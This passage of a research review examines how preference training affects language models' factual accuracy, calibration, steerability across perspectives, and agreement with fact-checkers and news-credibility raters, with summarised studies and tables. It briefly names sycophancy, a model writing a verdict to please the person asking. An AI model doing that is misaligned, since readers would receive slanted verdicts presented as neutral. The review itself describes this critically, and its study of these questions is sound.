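A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by making fewer claims. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, tried to prevent this by also rewarding answers for the number of statements they made, up to 100. Their score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of statements that Wikipedia supports) and coverage (the number of statements divided by 100). An answer with 60 statements, 54 of them supported, has a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.6, which gives a score of 0.72, just short of the 0.75 needed to count as a good answer. The method also labels individual sentences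 as good or bad, so a model can learn which part of an answer was wrong. Huang and Chen mixed in ordinary preference data and report that both accuracy and helpfulness improved.

These results are now old and come from small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also concern what a model writes from memory, and a model that makes fewer errors in a biography may still be no better at judging someone else's claim. It might even become worse at reporting false claims, since the training penalises false statements and neither method included summarising an unreliable source. Testing models on Zahraei and colleagues' document pairs before and after factuality tuning would show whether this happens.

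More recent work rewards the verdict itself. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train models to check claims with a search engine. The model can search up to three times, then must say whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient, and list the passages it relied on.

The reward has three parts. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 point. The choice of passages earns up to 1 more, equal to the number of passages in both the model's list and the reference list, divided by the number in either. The right label earns 2 points, except that for claims that are supported or refuted, the model gets 2 only if it found all the reference passages, and 1 if it found more than half.

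Suppose a model correctly refutes a claim, finds two of the three reference passages and adds an irrelevant one. It gets 1 point for the label, 0.5 for the passages and 1 for the format, a total of 2.5 out of 4. If it had guessed the same label without finding any passages, it would have scored only 1, the same as for a wrong label in the right format. Ordinary preference training does not include this safeguard against guessing.

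He and colleagues trained on two sets of claims, FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, then tested the models on new claims from both and on three other sets, FEVER, HOVER and SciFact. They report that label accuracy rose by up to 22 percentage points, and that in most cases this training beat both SFT and reinforcement learning without search. The 22 points is the best result across all the test data, so it doesn't show how large the gain was on the three unfamiliar sets. FEVER and HOVER are fairly close to the training data because their claims are also about Wikipedia content. SciFact is a harder test because its claims come from research papers. But the models were trained on the same task, claim verification, so a gain there would not be transfer from general preference training.

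The method also requires a settled answer to reward. To remove ambiguous and mislabelled claims, He and colleagues gave each claim and its evidence to GPT-4o and kept only the claims for which it chose exactly the right label and passages, about 70% of the total. The filter will have caught many labelling errors, but it probably also removed claims on which two careful fact-checkers would disagree.

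## Controlled training runs on questions with several defensible answers

When careful people can defend opposite answers to a question, a model that settles on one of them hasn't made an error, but it may have lost the useful ability to apply other standards. An editor, for example, might want to know how a headline looks to readers with a stricter idea of "misleading" than the model's.

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two effects of training. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model no longer adopts another perspective when the prompt asks for it. A cooking assistant that suggests meat dishes to users it knows nothing about has a narrow default, but it is still steerable if it switches to vegan dishes when a user mentions being vegan.

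### Training a model toward one side

The experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural dimension such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of the six dimensions, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, for a total of 12 runs. They set aside every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

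GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 all received SFT, but only GPT-4.1 mini received DPO and only Llama 3.1 received RLHF. Each trained copy answered the test questions with a neutral prompt, and then with instructions to follow one end of the dimension or the other. In a third test, called recognition, the copy was given a description of a perspective and had to choose the answer that expressed it. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the copy chose correctly for both ends.

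The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 with SFT. Its last column describes a repair discussed below.

| Measure | Original model | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The results were almost the same on the work and family questions, so the copies had learned to favour a value, not just a set of answers.

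SFT is imitation, so the DPO and RLHF runs are better evidence about preference training. With DPO, nearly every default answer moved to the trained side at all four values of β. Steerability stayed above 80% when β was 0.5 but fell below 25% when β was 20, which is within the range of 10 to 100 that developers usually use.

The RLHF runs are harder to interpret. The share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% at β = 5 to 92% at β = 1,000. At β = 10, on four of the dimensions, copies trained toward opposite ends finished with the same default, the one the original model had favoured. Theory predicts that the starting model's bias will outweigh the reward in this case. But those copies put only 13% of their probability, on average, on the two answer letters, so the multiple-choice scores reflect only a small part of what the models would have written.

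Written answers also complicate the claim that harder optimisation reduces steerability more. A language model rated how well the answers followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. The original Llama averaged 6.3. After RLHF, the average fell to 4.3 for copies trained with weaker optimisation pressure (β = 10) and to 5.4 for those trained with stronger pressure (β = 1,000).

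The multiple-choice test probably exaggerates the loss from SFT too. When the researchers asked the models to write an answer from the side they had not been trained on, compliance fell from 6.3 to 5.1. On average, the models still argued for a view they almost never picked from a list.

Collapse didn't require unanimous data. When Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a quarter of the training questions, the default still reached 93% at β = 1,000, and it reached 70% when they reversed 45%. The reward models trained on the 55/45 data had learned a typical gap of about 0.01 between the two answers, far below the 0.20 that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for such a split. These reward models had trained for only six or seven steps, so a better-trained one might produce a stronger collapse.

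Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one end of a single value. Nobody builds a chatbot that way, and they don't claim that their setup resembles a deployed model. Ordinary preference data pushes models in many directions, which may be why Zahraei and colleagues found that DPO had little effect on summaries of open disputes, although summarising a view is easier than adopting one. The one-sided runs show that preference training can make a model less steerable, but not how much a normal training recipe does so. Each configuration was run only once, so small differences between settings mean little.

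### Whether the model has lost the other view

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it can identify that answer but doesn't give it. The recognition test separates these cases because its prompts differ from the steering prompts only in the task. Dierking and colleagues classed most steering failures as "can't", because the model also failed the recognition test, and a smaller number as "won't".

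Saying that the model "can't" identify these perspectives overstates the result. The original Llama was steerable on 88% of the questions but recognised only 76% of them. On at least 12% of the questions, then, it followed perspectives that it had supposedly failed to identify.

The mismatch was larger on a second set of questions, taken from Pew Research Center surveys, on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. The original model was steerable on 46% of these political questions and recognised 13%. SFT toward one group lowered steerability to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, which suggests that losing recognition is not the main cause of losing steerability.

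The repair experiment is more persuasive. The researchers took the Llama copies whose steerability had collapsed after SFT and trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both ends of the dimension. Steerability returned to 95% on questions the copies had not trained on, while 90% of default answers stayed on the trained side. On the political survey questions, steerability rose to 66%, well above the original model's level.

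Some of this gain may come from the similar wording of the two kinds of prompt. The repair also made about 13% of the written answers unusable, including most of those from one of the 12 runs. But a little extra training could hardly have taught the model six cultural dimensions from nothing, so the one-sided training had probably made the other view hard to elicit but had not erased it. A developer could therefore give a model a firm default standard for "misleading" while preserving its ability to apply other people's standards.

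### Released models and a different kind of post-training

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, of models that people use. It assembles more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, and each task has many valid answers or answers that vary from person to person. In a typical task, the prompt contains one person's answers to several survey questions, and the model has to predict that person's next answer. The model must let the examples override its own expectations, so general knowledge isn't enough.

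The researchers tested the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned version was significantly worse or better than the pretrained version at choosing the right answer. In each row, the published counts add up to one fewer than the number of comparisons.

| Kind of task | Comparisons | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
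|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to people or distributions | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General ability | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Two of the seven improvements were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what the models had trained for.

On questions from the World Values Survey, instruction-tuned Gemma was only slightly less accurate than the pretrained version but far more confident. It predicted 40.4% of people's answers, compared with 42.1% for the pretrained version. But the average loss, a penalty for giving the person's real answer a low probability, rose from 1.5 to 4.1. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to giving that answer a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.1 to less than 2%.

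Calibration worsened in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's instruction-tuned version was better calibrated on four of the five datasets. The summary of the results omits this exception. If preference training itself caused the harm, Llama should have shown it too. Differences in how the companies trained their models seem to matter, but the released models differ in too many ways to say which ones.

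Sorensen and colleagues also tried a different form of post-training called Spectrum Tuning. It is SFT on sequences of a task description followed by many answers from the same source, such as many people's replies to one question. The model trains only on predicting the answers. If 60 out of 100 people call a headline misleading, the model minimises its loss by giving "misleading" a probability of 60%, whereas an ordinary SFT example would contain only one reply for the model to imitate.

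They then tested the models on seven datasets outside the training data, most of them distributions of human responses. The table gives the average distance between the models' answer probabilities and the target distribution, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Version | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 |
| Pretrained, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |
| Instruction-tuned, then Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |

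The pretrained models look better here than they would in use, because they put only about half their probability on valid answers and the researchers rescaled that half before measuring the distance. The last row is more relevant to preference training. Starting from the instruction-tuned model did not worsen the final match, so more training could undo whatever the original post-training had done to the distribution. Like the recognition training results, this suggests that post-training changed what the model tends to produce rather than erasing what it learned in pretraining.

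Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as pretrained models on tests of general ability, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones, so using it in place of normal post-training would likely lose some of that ability.

### Which stage damages calibration

An instruction-tuned model has usually been through SFT, preference training and sometimes more, so those comparisons can't show which stage caused a change. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tried to separate the stages using an early open model, LLaMA 7B. They measured calibration after pretraining, after SFT and after RLHF, as the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 65 right, the gap is 15 points.

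SFT made calibration worse on all three tasks: predicting ordinary text, recalling facts from Wikipedia and answering multiple-choice exam questions. The damage generally grew with more training and was greatest with Alpaca, a set of examples that an OpenAI model had generated from a small number of human-written ones. RLHF on top of the Alpaca model caused no significant further harm, even after three passes through the data.

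On this evidence, the overconfidence that preference training should cause in theory comes from the stage before it, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They had found that LoRA limits the damage from SFT, so it may also have limited the damage from RLHF and made RLHF look harmless. The preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people, and the model is more than three years old.

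Even good calibration wouldn't show a newsroom which claims divide people. Suppose 60% of raters call a post hateful, and the official label is the majority's. A model that is 100% confident in that label is perfectly calibrated, because it is right, but its confidence doesn't reflect the other 40% of raters. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use a similar example to argue that predicting disagreement is a separate skill.

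### Predicting how raters will split

Ni and colleagues measured that skill by asking models what share of human raters would give an item a positive label. The items were social-media posts that raters had checked for hate speech or three kinds of emotion, and pairs of chatbot answers that raters had compared. For each of the five labels, they used 1,000 random items, many of which the raters agreed on, and 200 items on which at least a third of the raters disagreed with the majority.

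They compared what they call RLHF models with what they call RLVR models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The RLHF models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, on the high-disagreement items when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Label | RLHF, direct answer | RLHF, reasoning first | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
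| Hate speech | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 27 | 20 | 24 |
| Positive emotion | 29 | 24 | 26 |
| Negative emotion | 28 | 22 | 26 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 22 | 19 | 25 |

Reasoning helped the RLHF models on all five labels. The RLVR models, which always reason at length, did worse than the RLHF models with reasoning on all five labels, but better than the RLHF models without reasoning on four. When the prompt included worked examples, the RLVR models mostly did worse than the RLHF models, with or without reasoning. Across all 50 comparisons on these items, the RLVR model did better in only 18%.

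Every average error in the table exceeds 17 points. Always answering "50%" would never be off by more than that, because the true share on every high-disagreement item lies between a third and two thirds. That strategy depends on knowing that the items are divisive, but the models were supposed to be able to identify divisive items.

On the random items, by contrast, the RLVR models' estimates were closer to the raters' split in 62% of comparisons, though they weren't significantly better or worse at judging which items would cause more disagreement. A model that expects raters to agree will usually be right when most items are easy. Ni and colleagues read a sample of hate-speech cases in which DeepSeek's R1 and V3 gave very different answers. In 85% of them, R1, the RLVR model, assumed that all raters would apply the written guidelines the same way, while V3 considered how people's backgrounds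 might affect their reading.

The labels RLHF and RLVR are imprecise. Four of the five RLVR models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's output, and R1 had a final stage with preference-based rewards. The smallest RLHF model belongs to the Tülu family, whose recipe includes RLVR. Each pair shares a base model, but the rest of the training differs. The comparison also includes no pretrained models, so the results can't show whether RLHF improved or weakened the skill. They do suggest that a newsroom shouldn't assume a stronger reasoning model will be better at flagging disputed items.

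Ni and colleagues also estimated the raters' split by asking the model for the most likely label ten times and counting the replies. Asking the model to state the share directly was more accurate in 98% of comparisons on the high-disagreement items. This result bears directly on the theory of amplification, which concerns how often a model gives each answer. A model that always answers "misleading" may therefore still be able to report, when asked, that many people would disagree.

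### Fitting a model to people's answers

Developers can train a model on survey results to make its own answers match the spread of human opinion, but the match may not carry over to questions no survey has asked. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested whether it does, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1,506 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. For each question, the training target was the percentage of people who chose each option.

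On unseen questions, the trained model's answers were an average distance of 0.13 from the public's, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Raising the original model's sampling temperature, which only makes its answers less certain, reduced the distance to 0.17, so about half of the gain required no new knowledge of public opinion.

Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. The match improved in all but one pairing. Some of the largest gains came when the model was trained on questions about politics or Covid-19 and tested on questions about trust in institutions and misinformation. Those test questions are about the closest this experiment comes to news credibility. The result is encouraging for predicting what the public trusts, but it doesn't show whether the public is right.

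After training on the survey data, the model gave fewer correct answers on almost all of the 15 exam subjects that Jo reports. A second model, trained on the distribution of answers to questions from the game show *Family Feud*, did better on exam questions but told jokes without punchlines and left about a third of its stories unfinished. Jo calls these side effects unpredictable. It's hard to conclude more from one very small model, but the exam results suggest a risk for fact-checking, since training a model to match divided opinion might make it less accurate on claims that have a settled answer.

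Dierking and colleagues propose a way to limit the training to questions where a spread is wanted. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and the objective adds a penalty for straying from that target to the usual RLHF reward. For a single prompt, the best solution is

$$p^{*}(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}$$

Here s is a perspective, p_RLHF is how often a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express it, q is the target frequency, and α rises from 0 to 1 as the new penalty gets heavier relative to the old one. Suppose the model would call a headline misleading 98% of the time after ordinary RLHF, and the target is 60%. It would do so about 90% of the time at α = 0.5 and about 68% at α = 0.9. The new penalty would not change how the model chooses among wordings of the same verdict, so the model could keep the clarity and courtesy it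 learned through RLHF.

The version they trained is less precise because it pools the answers to all the prompts that touch on a dimension. Measuring the spread for every prompt would take many samples. In two preliminary runs, the pooled answers moved closer to the target while the reward on another dimension rose. Pooling would not work for fact-checking, because a model could meet a 60/40 target by calling six out of ten headlines misleading with complete certainty, without reflecting the disagreement about any one headline.

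### One verdict, the spread or the view requested

Developers can use these methods to train models for different goals, but the methods don't determine which goal is right. Dierking and colleagues treat that choice as a separate, normative problem, and under the pluralism target the developer makes it.

A single verdict is easiest to defend when the label records a checkable fact. If 40% of people believe that vaccines alter human DNA, a model that agrees with them 40% of the time is wrong 40% of the time. Readers who ask whether a claim is true also want an answer, and a list of views can make a weak position look respectable. The objection is that many labels don't record a checkable fact. A single verdict on whether a headline is misleading presents one standard as the only one, and if millions of people use the same model, that standard gains more influence than any single newspaper's.

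Matching the spread of opinion avoids that, but only for someone who sees many answers. If a model says "misleading" to six readers out of ten and "not misleading" to the other four, each reader gets one confident verdict and none learns that people disagree. Stating the split within the answer would be more useful, and models also do this more accurately. Even then, someone has to choose whose opinions count. Jo's model matches Americans who answer Pew surveys, and a Malaysian reader might reasonably want a different population.

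Giving the view that the user requests leaves the choice with the user. This suits an editor who wants to apply a particular organisation's definition, but it requires the steerability that one-sided training damages. The risk is that a partisan can request a verdict that favours their side and then quote it. The wording of the answer matters because anyone can check "Under this organisation's criteria, the site fails" against those criteria, whereas writing "The site is unreliable" to please the person asking is sycophancy.

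Developers' published aims on political questions combine these options. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asked for a fair description of the significant views, with more attention to those with better evidence. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it wanted people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair, and that Claude should not volunteer political opinions. Neither company was aiming to reproduce the public's answers in proportion, so a poor match between their models' answers and survey percentages isn't by itself evidence that their training failed.

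For many disputed claims, a model can use different options for different parts of its answer. With the claim about people in the UK who had declined a Covid-19 vaccine, it could state as fact that the count included children who had never been offered one, and add that the verdict also depends on what "declined" means.

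## Comparisons of released models with fact-checkers and news raters

Controlled training runs can show how preference training changes a model, but not how well finished models judge claims and news sites. Researchers have measured that by comparing released chatbots' answers with fact-checkers' verdicts on claims or professional raters' scores for news sites. None of these comparisons includes the same model before preference training, so they can't show whether the training helped or harmed the model's judgment.

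### PolitiFact verdicts from memory

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They collected 24,611 claims that PolitiFact had judged between 2007 and October 2024. They tested the cheaper models on about 12,000 of these claims, and the reasoning and search models on 6,137 of those 12,000. The cheaper models scored almost the same on both sets, so the figures below all come from the smaller one.

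PolitiFact has six verdicts: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and "pants on fire", which is for false claims that are also ridiculous. Each model received a claim and the name of whoever made it, then chose one of the six verdicts or "not enough information".

When models had to rely on memory, most were right no more often than a program that always answers "false", which would be right 31% of the time because PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the 6,137 claims false. GPT-4o was right 27% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 32%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did best, at 42%.

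DeVerna and colleagues mainly report macro F1, which doesn't reward that strategy. For each verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it gives that verdict) and recall (the share of claims with that verdict that it identifies). Macro F1 averages these scores over the six verdicts, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones. The program that always answers "false" would score 0.08, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for o1. The models' answers evidently reflect some information about the claims, but not enough to separate six verdicts reliably.

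Both measures count a near miss as fully wrong. If PolitiFact rated a claim false, "mostly false" is as wrong as "true". DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was right almost 70% of the time on PolitiFact claims, after the researchers reduced the six verdicts to true and false. The largest PaLM-2 model that Bashlovkina and colleagues tested reached 80% balanced accuracy on yes-or-no questions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in the finer distinctions, where two careful people are also most likely to disagree. In the instructions to the models, a mostly true claim "needs clarification or additional information", while a half-true one leaves out important details. DeVerna and colleagues did not have a second team of fact-checkers judge the same claims, so nobody knows how close to 100% a competent person would get.

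Some of the claims are also hard to judge from text alone. One claim is that a video shows Elon Musk calling Oreos "satanic", but the models could not watch the video. Bashlovkina and colleagues removed such claims from their test set, which is another reason to expect higher scores there.

In theory, preference training pushes models towards middling verdicts that few raters rank last. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, roughly fits this prediction. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "mostly false" to about 70% of the claims, and it almost never answered "true". But a small model may favour one verdict because it can't tell them apart, and only a comparison with a checkpoint from before preference training could show whether the training made this worse.

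Reasoning helped a little. Three of the four reasoning models had a higher macro F1 than the standard models DeVerna and colleagues compared them with, by 0.06 on average. The fourth, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, was 0.03 lower. The fairest comparison is between DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model. R1 was right 31% of the time and V3 26%. All these models date from March 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have memorized more. There seems to be no equivalent test of models released in 2026.

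### Adding evidence

DeVerna and colleagues gave the models evidence in two ways. Some models could search the web. Separately, the researchers used GPT-3.5 to summarise PolitiFact's articles, then put the summaries that best matched each claim into the prompt. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, and its last column shows the results with six summaries per prompt. The search figures for the two GPT models come from separate search versions of those models.

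| Model | From memory | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 61% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32% | 29% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | – | 85% |
| o1 | 42% | – | 87% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20% | – | 41% |

The last column overstates how well the models weigh evidence, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries included the one for the claim being judged 98% of the time, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that leading models can map evidence to the correct label when they have good information. To show that, they would need to repeat the test without the verdicts. The test is also weak evidence of how well models would judge new claims, for which PolitiFact's archive would have no matching article.

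Even copying takes some skill. Llama 3.2 3B had the same summaries as the other models and still got most verdicts wrong.

Web search has a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. Even if all of those answers were right, about 57% of the others must also have been right, roughly twice GPT-4o's rate from memory. So the gain doesn't come only from verdicts that the model found and linked. In the other answers, though, the model may have read the PolitiFact article without linking to it, or read another organisation's fact-check.

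Search did not improve Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance. The model included a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, so it may rarely have used the search tool.

Apart from PolitiFact, the GPT search models often cited other fact-checkers, large news organisations and government sites. Most of the cited sources had high NewsGuard scores and left-leaning audiences, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They measured a site's lean by which party's supporters shared links to it on Twitter, not by what it published. They didn't test whether the models' verdicts were harsher on one party.

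These results suggest that access to evidence matters much more for a model's fact-checking than its general conduct does. Search raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 50 points. When answering from memory, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which different companies trained on different preferences, were only one point apart. But this doesn't show that preference training has a small effect, because all 15 models are finished products. If preference training had raised every model's accuracy by ten points, or lowered it by ten, the differences between them would be the same.

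Even if evidence matters most, preference training could still affect verdicts by changing whether a model searches, which sources it relies on and whether it reports them accurately. Zahraei and colleagues found that DPO made models misreport documents whose claims they reject. PolitiFact's articles would rarely cause that problem, since they usually debunk such claims. Two people who compared 100 of the summaries with the original articles found at most minor errors. On the open web, though, a model would also find pages that make the false claim. Training models to search and cite the right passages, as in Veri-R1, may therefore improve accuracy more than further training in general conduct.

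### The date and the speaker

A verdict can depend on when someone made the claim. Mike Pence said that abortion law in the United States was "today" closer to that of China and North Korea than to that of Western Europe, and PolitiFact rated the statement mostly false. The Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, so judging the claim requires knowing when he made it. DeVerna and colleagues did not include a date in their prompt.

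Bashlovkina and colleagues tested the effect of adding the date and country to the prompt, using the middle-sized PaLM-2. Balanced accuracy rose only from 71% to 72%. The model accepted more of the true claims (67%, up from 62%) but rejected fewer of the false ones (77%, down from 80%). Missing dates therefore explain little of the average error, even if they change the verdict on some claims.

Adding Google search results instead raised balanced accuracy to 74%, a far smaller gain than GPT-4o got from search. A yes-or-no test leaves less room for improvement. The researchers also limited the results by date and country, which may have excluded some of the fact-checks that GPT-4o Search could read.

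Older claims and the articles debunking them have had longer to spread across the web, so models that had mostly memorised PolitiFact's verdicts should do better on older claims than on recent ones. DeVerna and colleagues found that scores were largely stable from year to year. The scores were also so low that there is little sign the models had memorised many verdicts.

The prompts did name the speaker, and a well-known politician's name reveals the party. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked six models where the two main American parties stand on issues such as health insurance, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure accuracy, they compared the answers with the positions the parties' supporters gave for themselves in surveys.

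Their measure of exaggeration, γ, assumes that a model starts from a party's true average and moves it away from the other party's:

$$\text{predicted average} = \text{true average} + \gamma \times (\text{true average} - \text{other party's average})$$

A γ of zero means no exaggeration. On the political questions, γ averaged 0.44 for people asked to place the parties and 0.89 for GPT-4, though it varied widely between questions for both. If Republicans average 5 on an issue and Democrats 3, then at those values people would put the Republican Party at about 5.9 and GPT-4 would put it at about 6.8, close to the end of the scale.

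A model with such an exaggerated picture might judge a claim by who made it. Jeoung and colleagues ran a preliminary test of this on misinformation. Telling the models the speaker's party did little to help them separate true statements from false ones, but their accuracy varied with the party named in the prompt. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich news release, describes a related effect. Models judged identical texts differently when told that someone else had written them, and were especially harsh on texts they were told were Chinese.

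Neither result shows how much of the error DeVerna and colleagues reported comes from speakers' names. A researcher could find out by giving a model the same claim under a Democrat's name, a Republican's name and no name. Comparing checkpoints this way would be a good test of preference training because it would separate any change in the name's effect from a change in what the model knows.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

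NewsGuard's journalists score a news site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria. According to *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, these include whether the site repeatedly publishes false content, regularly corrects its errors and discloses who owns and finances it. NewsGuard treats a site that scores 60 or more as reliable.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared six models' judgments with NewsGuard's ratings: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. They gave each model the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

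The models' ratings matched NewsGuard's for 85–97% of the sites NewsGuard rated unreliable. They matched less often for reliable sites, of which Llama 4 Maverick labeled 35% unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%.

Part of the reason may be that a homepage doesn't show everything NewsGuard looks for, such as whether the site corrects its errors. The models may also have applied a stricter standard for "reliable" than NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. In that case, they could rank the sites well and still misclassify many. Asking the models for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer would show whether that happened.

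Media Bias/Fact Check, another organisation that rates news outlets, had rated 916 of the same sites as having low, medium or high credibility. The models were often over 90% accurate on the low and high groups. But in the medium group, GPT-4o mini called 75% of sites unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick called 77% unreliable, while Gemini's answers were more evenly split. Neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" is clearly wrong for a medium-credibility site, so the medium-group figures reflect where each model draws the line more than how accurate it is.

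Loru and colleagues also compared a model with ordinary readers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash open a site's homepage and up to two articles, score the site on five criteria and then give a verdict. Fifty people followed the same steps. On 27 Italian sites, the model identified all the unreliable ones but had trouble identifying the reliable ones, as before. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

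The model and the people both usually ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. The model also put transparency about ownership in its top three, while people rarely chose it and gave more weight to tone and the quality of the writing. If preference training had only taught models to judge news as ordinary raters do, we would expect the model to favor tone and writing quality over transparency about ownership. But the model chose its criteria before it read the site, and it may have been repeating advice from web pages about judging news without applying it.

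### Errors by political lean

Among sites NewsGuard considers reliable, the models called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The models tended to overrate centrist and left-leaning sites. To keep larger groups from dominating, Loru and colleagues drew 40 sites from each combination of political lean and reliability 10,000 times and averaged the error rates.

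They think extreme rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training data, so models give lower credibility ratings to legitimate right-leaning outlets that use some of the same language. They don't think the models have partisan preferences.

The cut-off could also produce part of the pattern. A model with no political bias would still misjudge more sites that score 62 than sites that score 95. If most right-leaning sites that pass score just above 60, the model would misjudge more of them. But it would also mistake sites just below 60 for reliable ones. The cut-off can therefore explain why the models' errors on right-leaning sites mainly went one way only if few unreliable right-leaning sites score close to 60. Comparing left- and right-leaning sites with the same NewsGuard score would show how much of the pattern comes from the cut-off.

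A 2026 comparison shows a similar pattern. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt asked Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B to rate 47 outlets from the United States and Germany. They compared the ratings with experts' assessments and with survey answers from people of different political views. On American outlets, all three models were closest to people on the centre-left. On German outlets, the models differed in whose views they matched.

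A match with centre-left readers could mean that the models share those readers' bias, or that those readers are closer to the experts on American news. The German results make it less likely that preference training gives models the same political lean everywhere. The results are consistent with models learning about each country's media from what people write online, which would happen mostly in pretraining.

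### Judging the text or the name

To find out what the models respond to, Loru and colleagues asked each one to list keywords that explained its verdict and keywords from the homepage that had decided it. For reliable sites, the explanations often mentioned neutrality and transparency, and some models picked out "local news" on the page. For unreliable sites, the homepage keywords included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Reliable and unreliable sites looked much more alike when the models listed keywords that only summarised the page, so the sites seem to cover similar topics in different ways.

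Right-leaning keywords were also more common among the unreliable sites. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated each keyword's lean from the political labels that the same models had given the sites. If a model tended to label unreliable sites as right-leaning, the words on those sites would count as right-leaning too.

Loru and colleagues think their results suggest that models rely on word associations and prior knowledge where a person would reason from evidence. They call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia". The keywords can't establish this, since a model's explanation of its verdict may have little to do with what produced it. Homepages full of "deep state" stories may also deserve a low rating, and a human rater might point to the same words. An experiment could test whether the words affect the verdict by adding or removing them and asking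 the model for a new one.

In a simpler test, Loru and colleagues gave two of the models only a site's web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the homepage, so the homepage text added almost nothing. Both models must already have contained a good deal of information about these sites.

A model may have learned an outlet's general reputation from thousands of pages that mention it, and many editors also rely on reputation when deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar report. Alternatively, the model may have memorised a published rating, in which case comparing its judgments with that rating partly tests its memory. NewsGuard restricts the publication of its scores, so fewer of them should be on the open web. But other organisations publish their ratings, which are similar enough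 to NewsGuard's that memorising one set would help a model match another.

Researchers can reduce this problem by testing sites that launched after a model's training data ends. They could also show a model one site's homepage under another site's address and see whether its rating matches the page or the address. *LLMs left, right, and center* (2024) compares GPT-4's labels for outlets' politics, based on their addresses alone, with those of Media Bias/Fact Check. Its hypothesis is that accuracy depends on how well known an outlet is. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) builds on the methods that human experts use to check outlets. Giving a model specific criteria makes its reasons easier to check, but if it recognises the outlet, it can still base its answers on the outlet's reputation.

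Memorised ratings, like memorised fact-checks, matter less when researchers compare matched checkpoints, and the test with addresses alone could even help explain an improvement. If the later checkpoint improves only when it is given the homepage, it has probably become better at judging the text. If it improves equally with the address alone, preference training has more likely made it readier to use information it had already learned.

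### When the raters disagree

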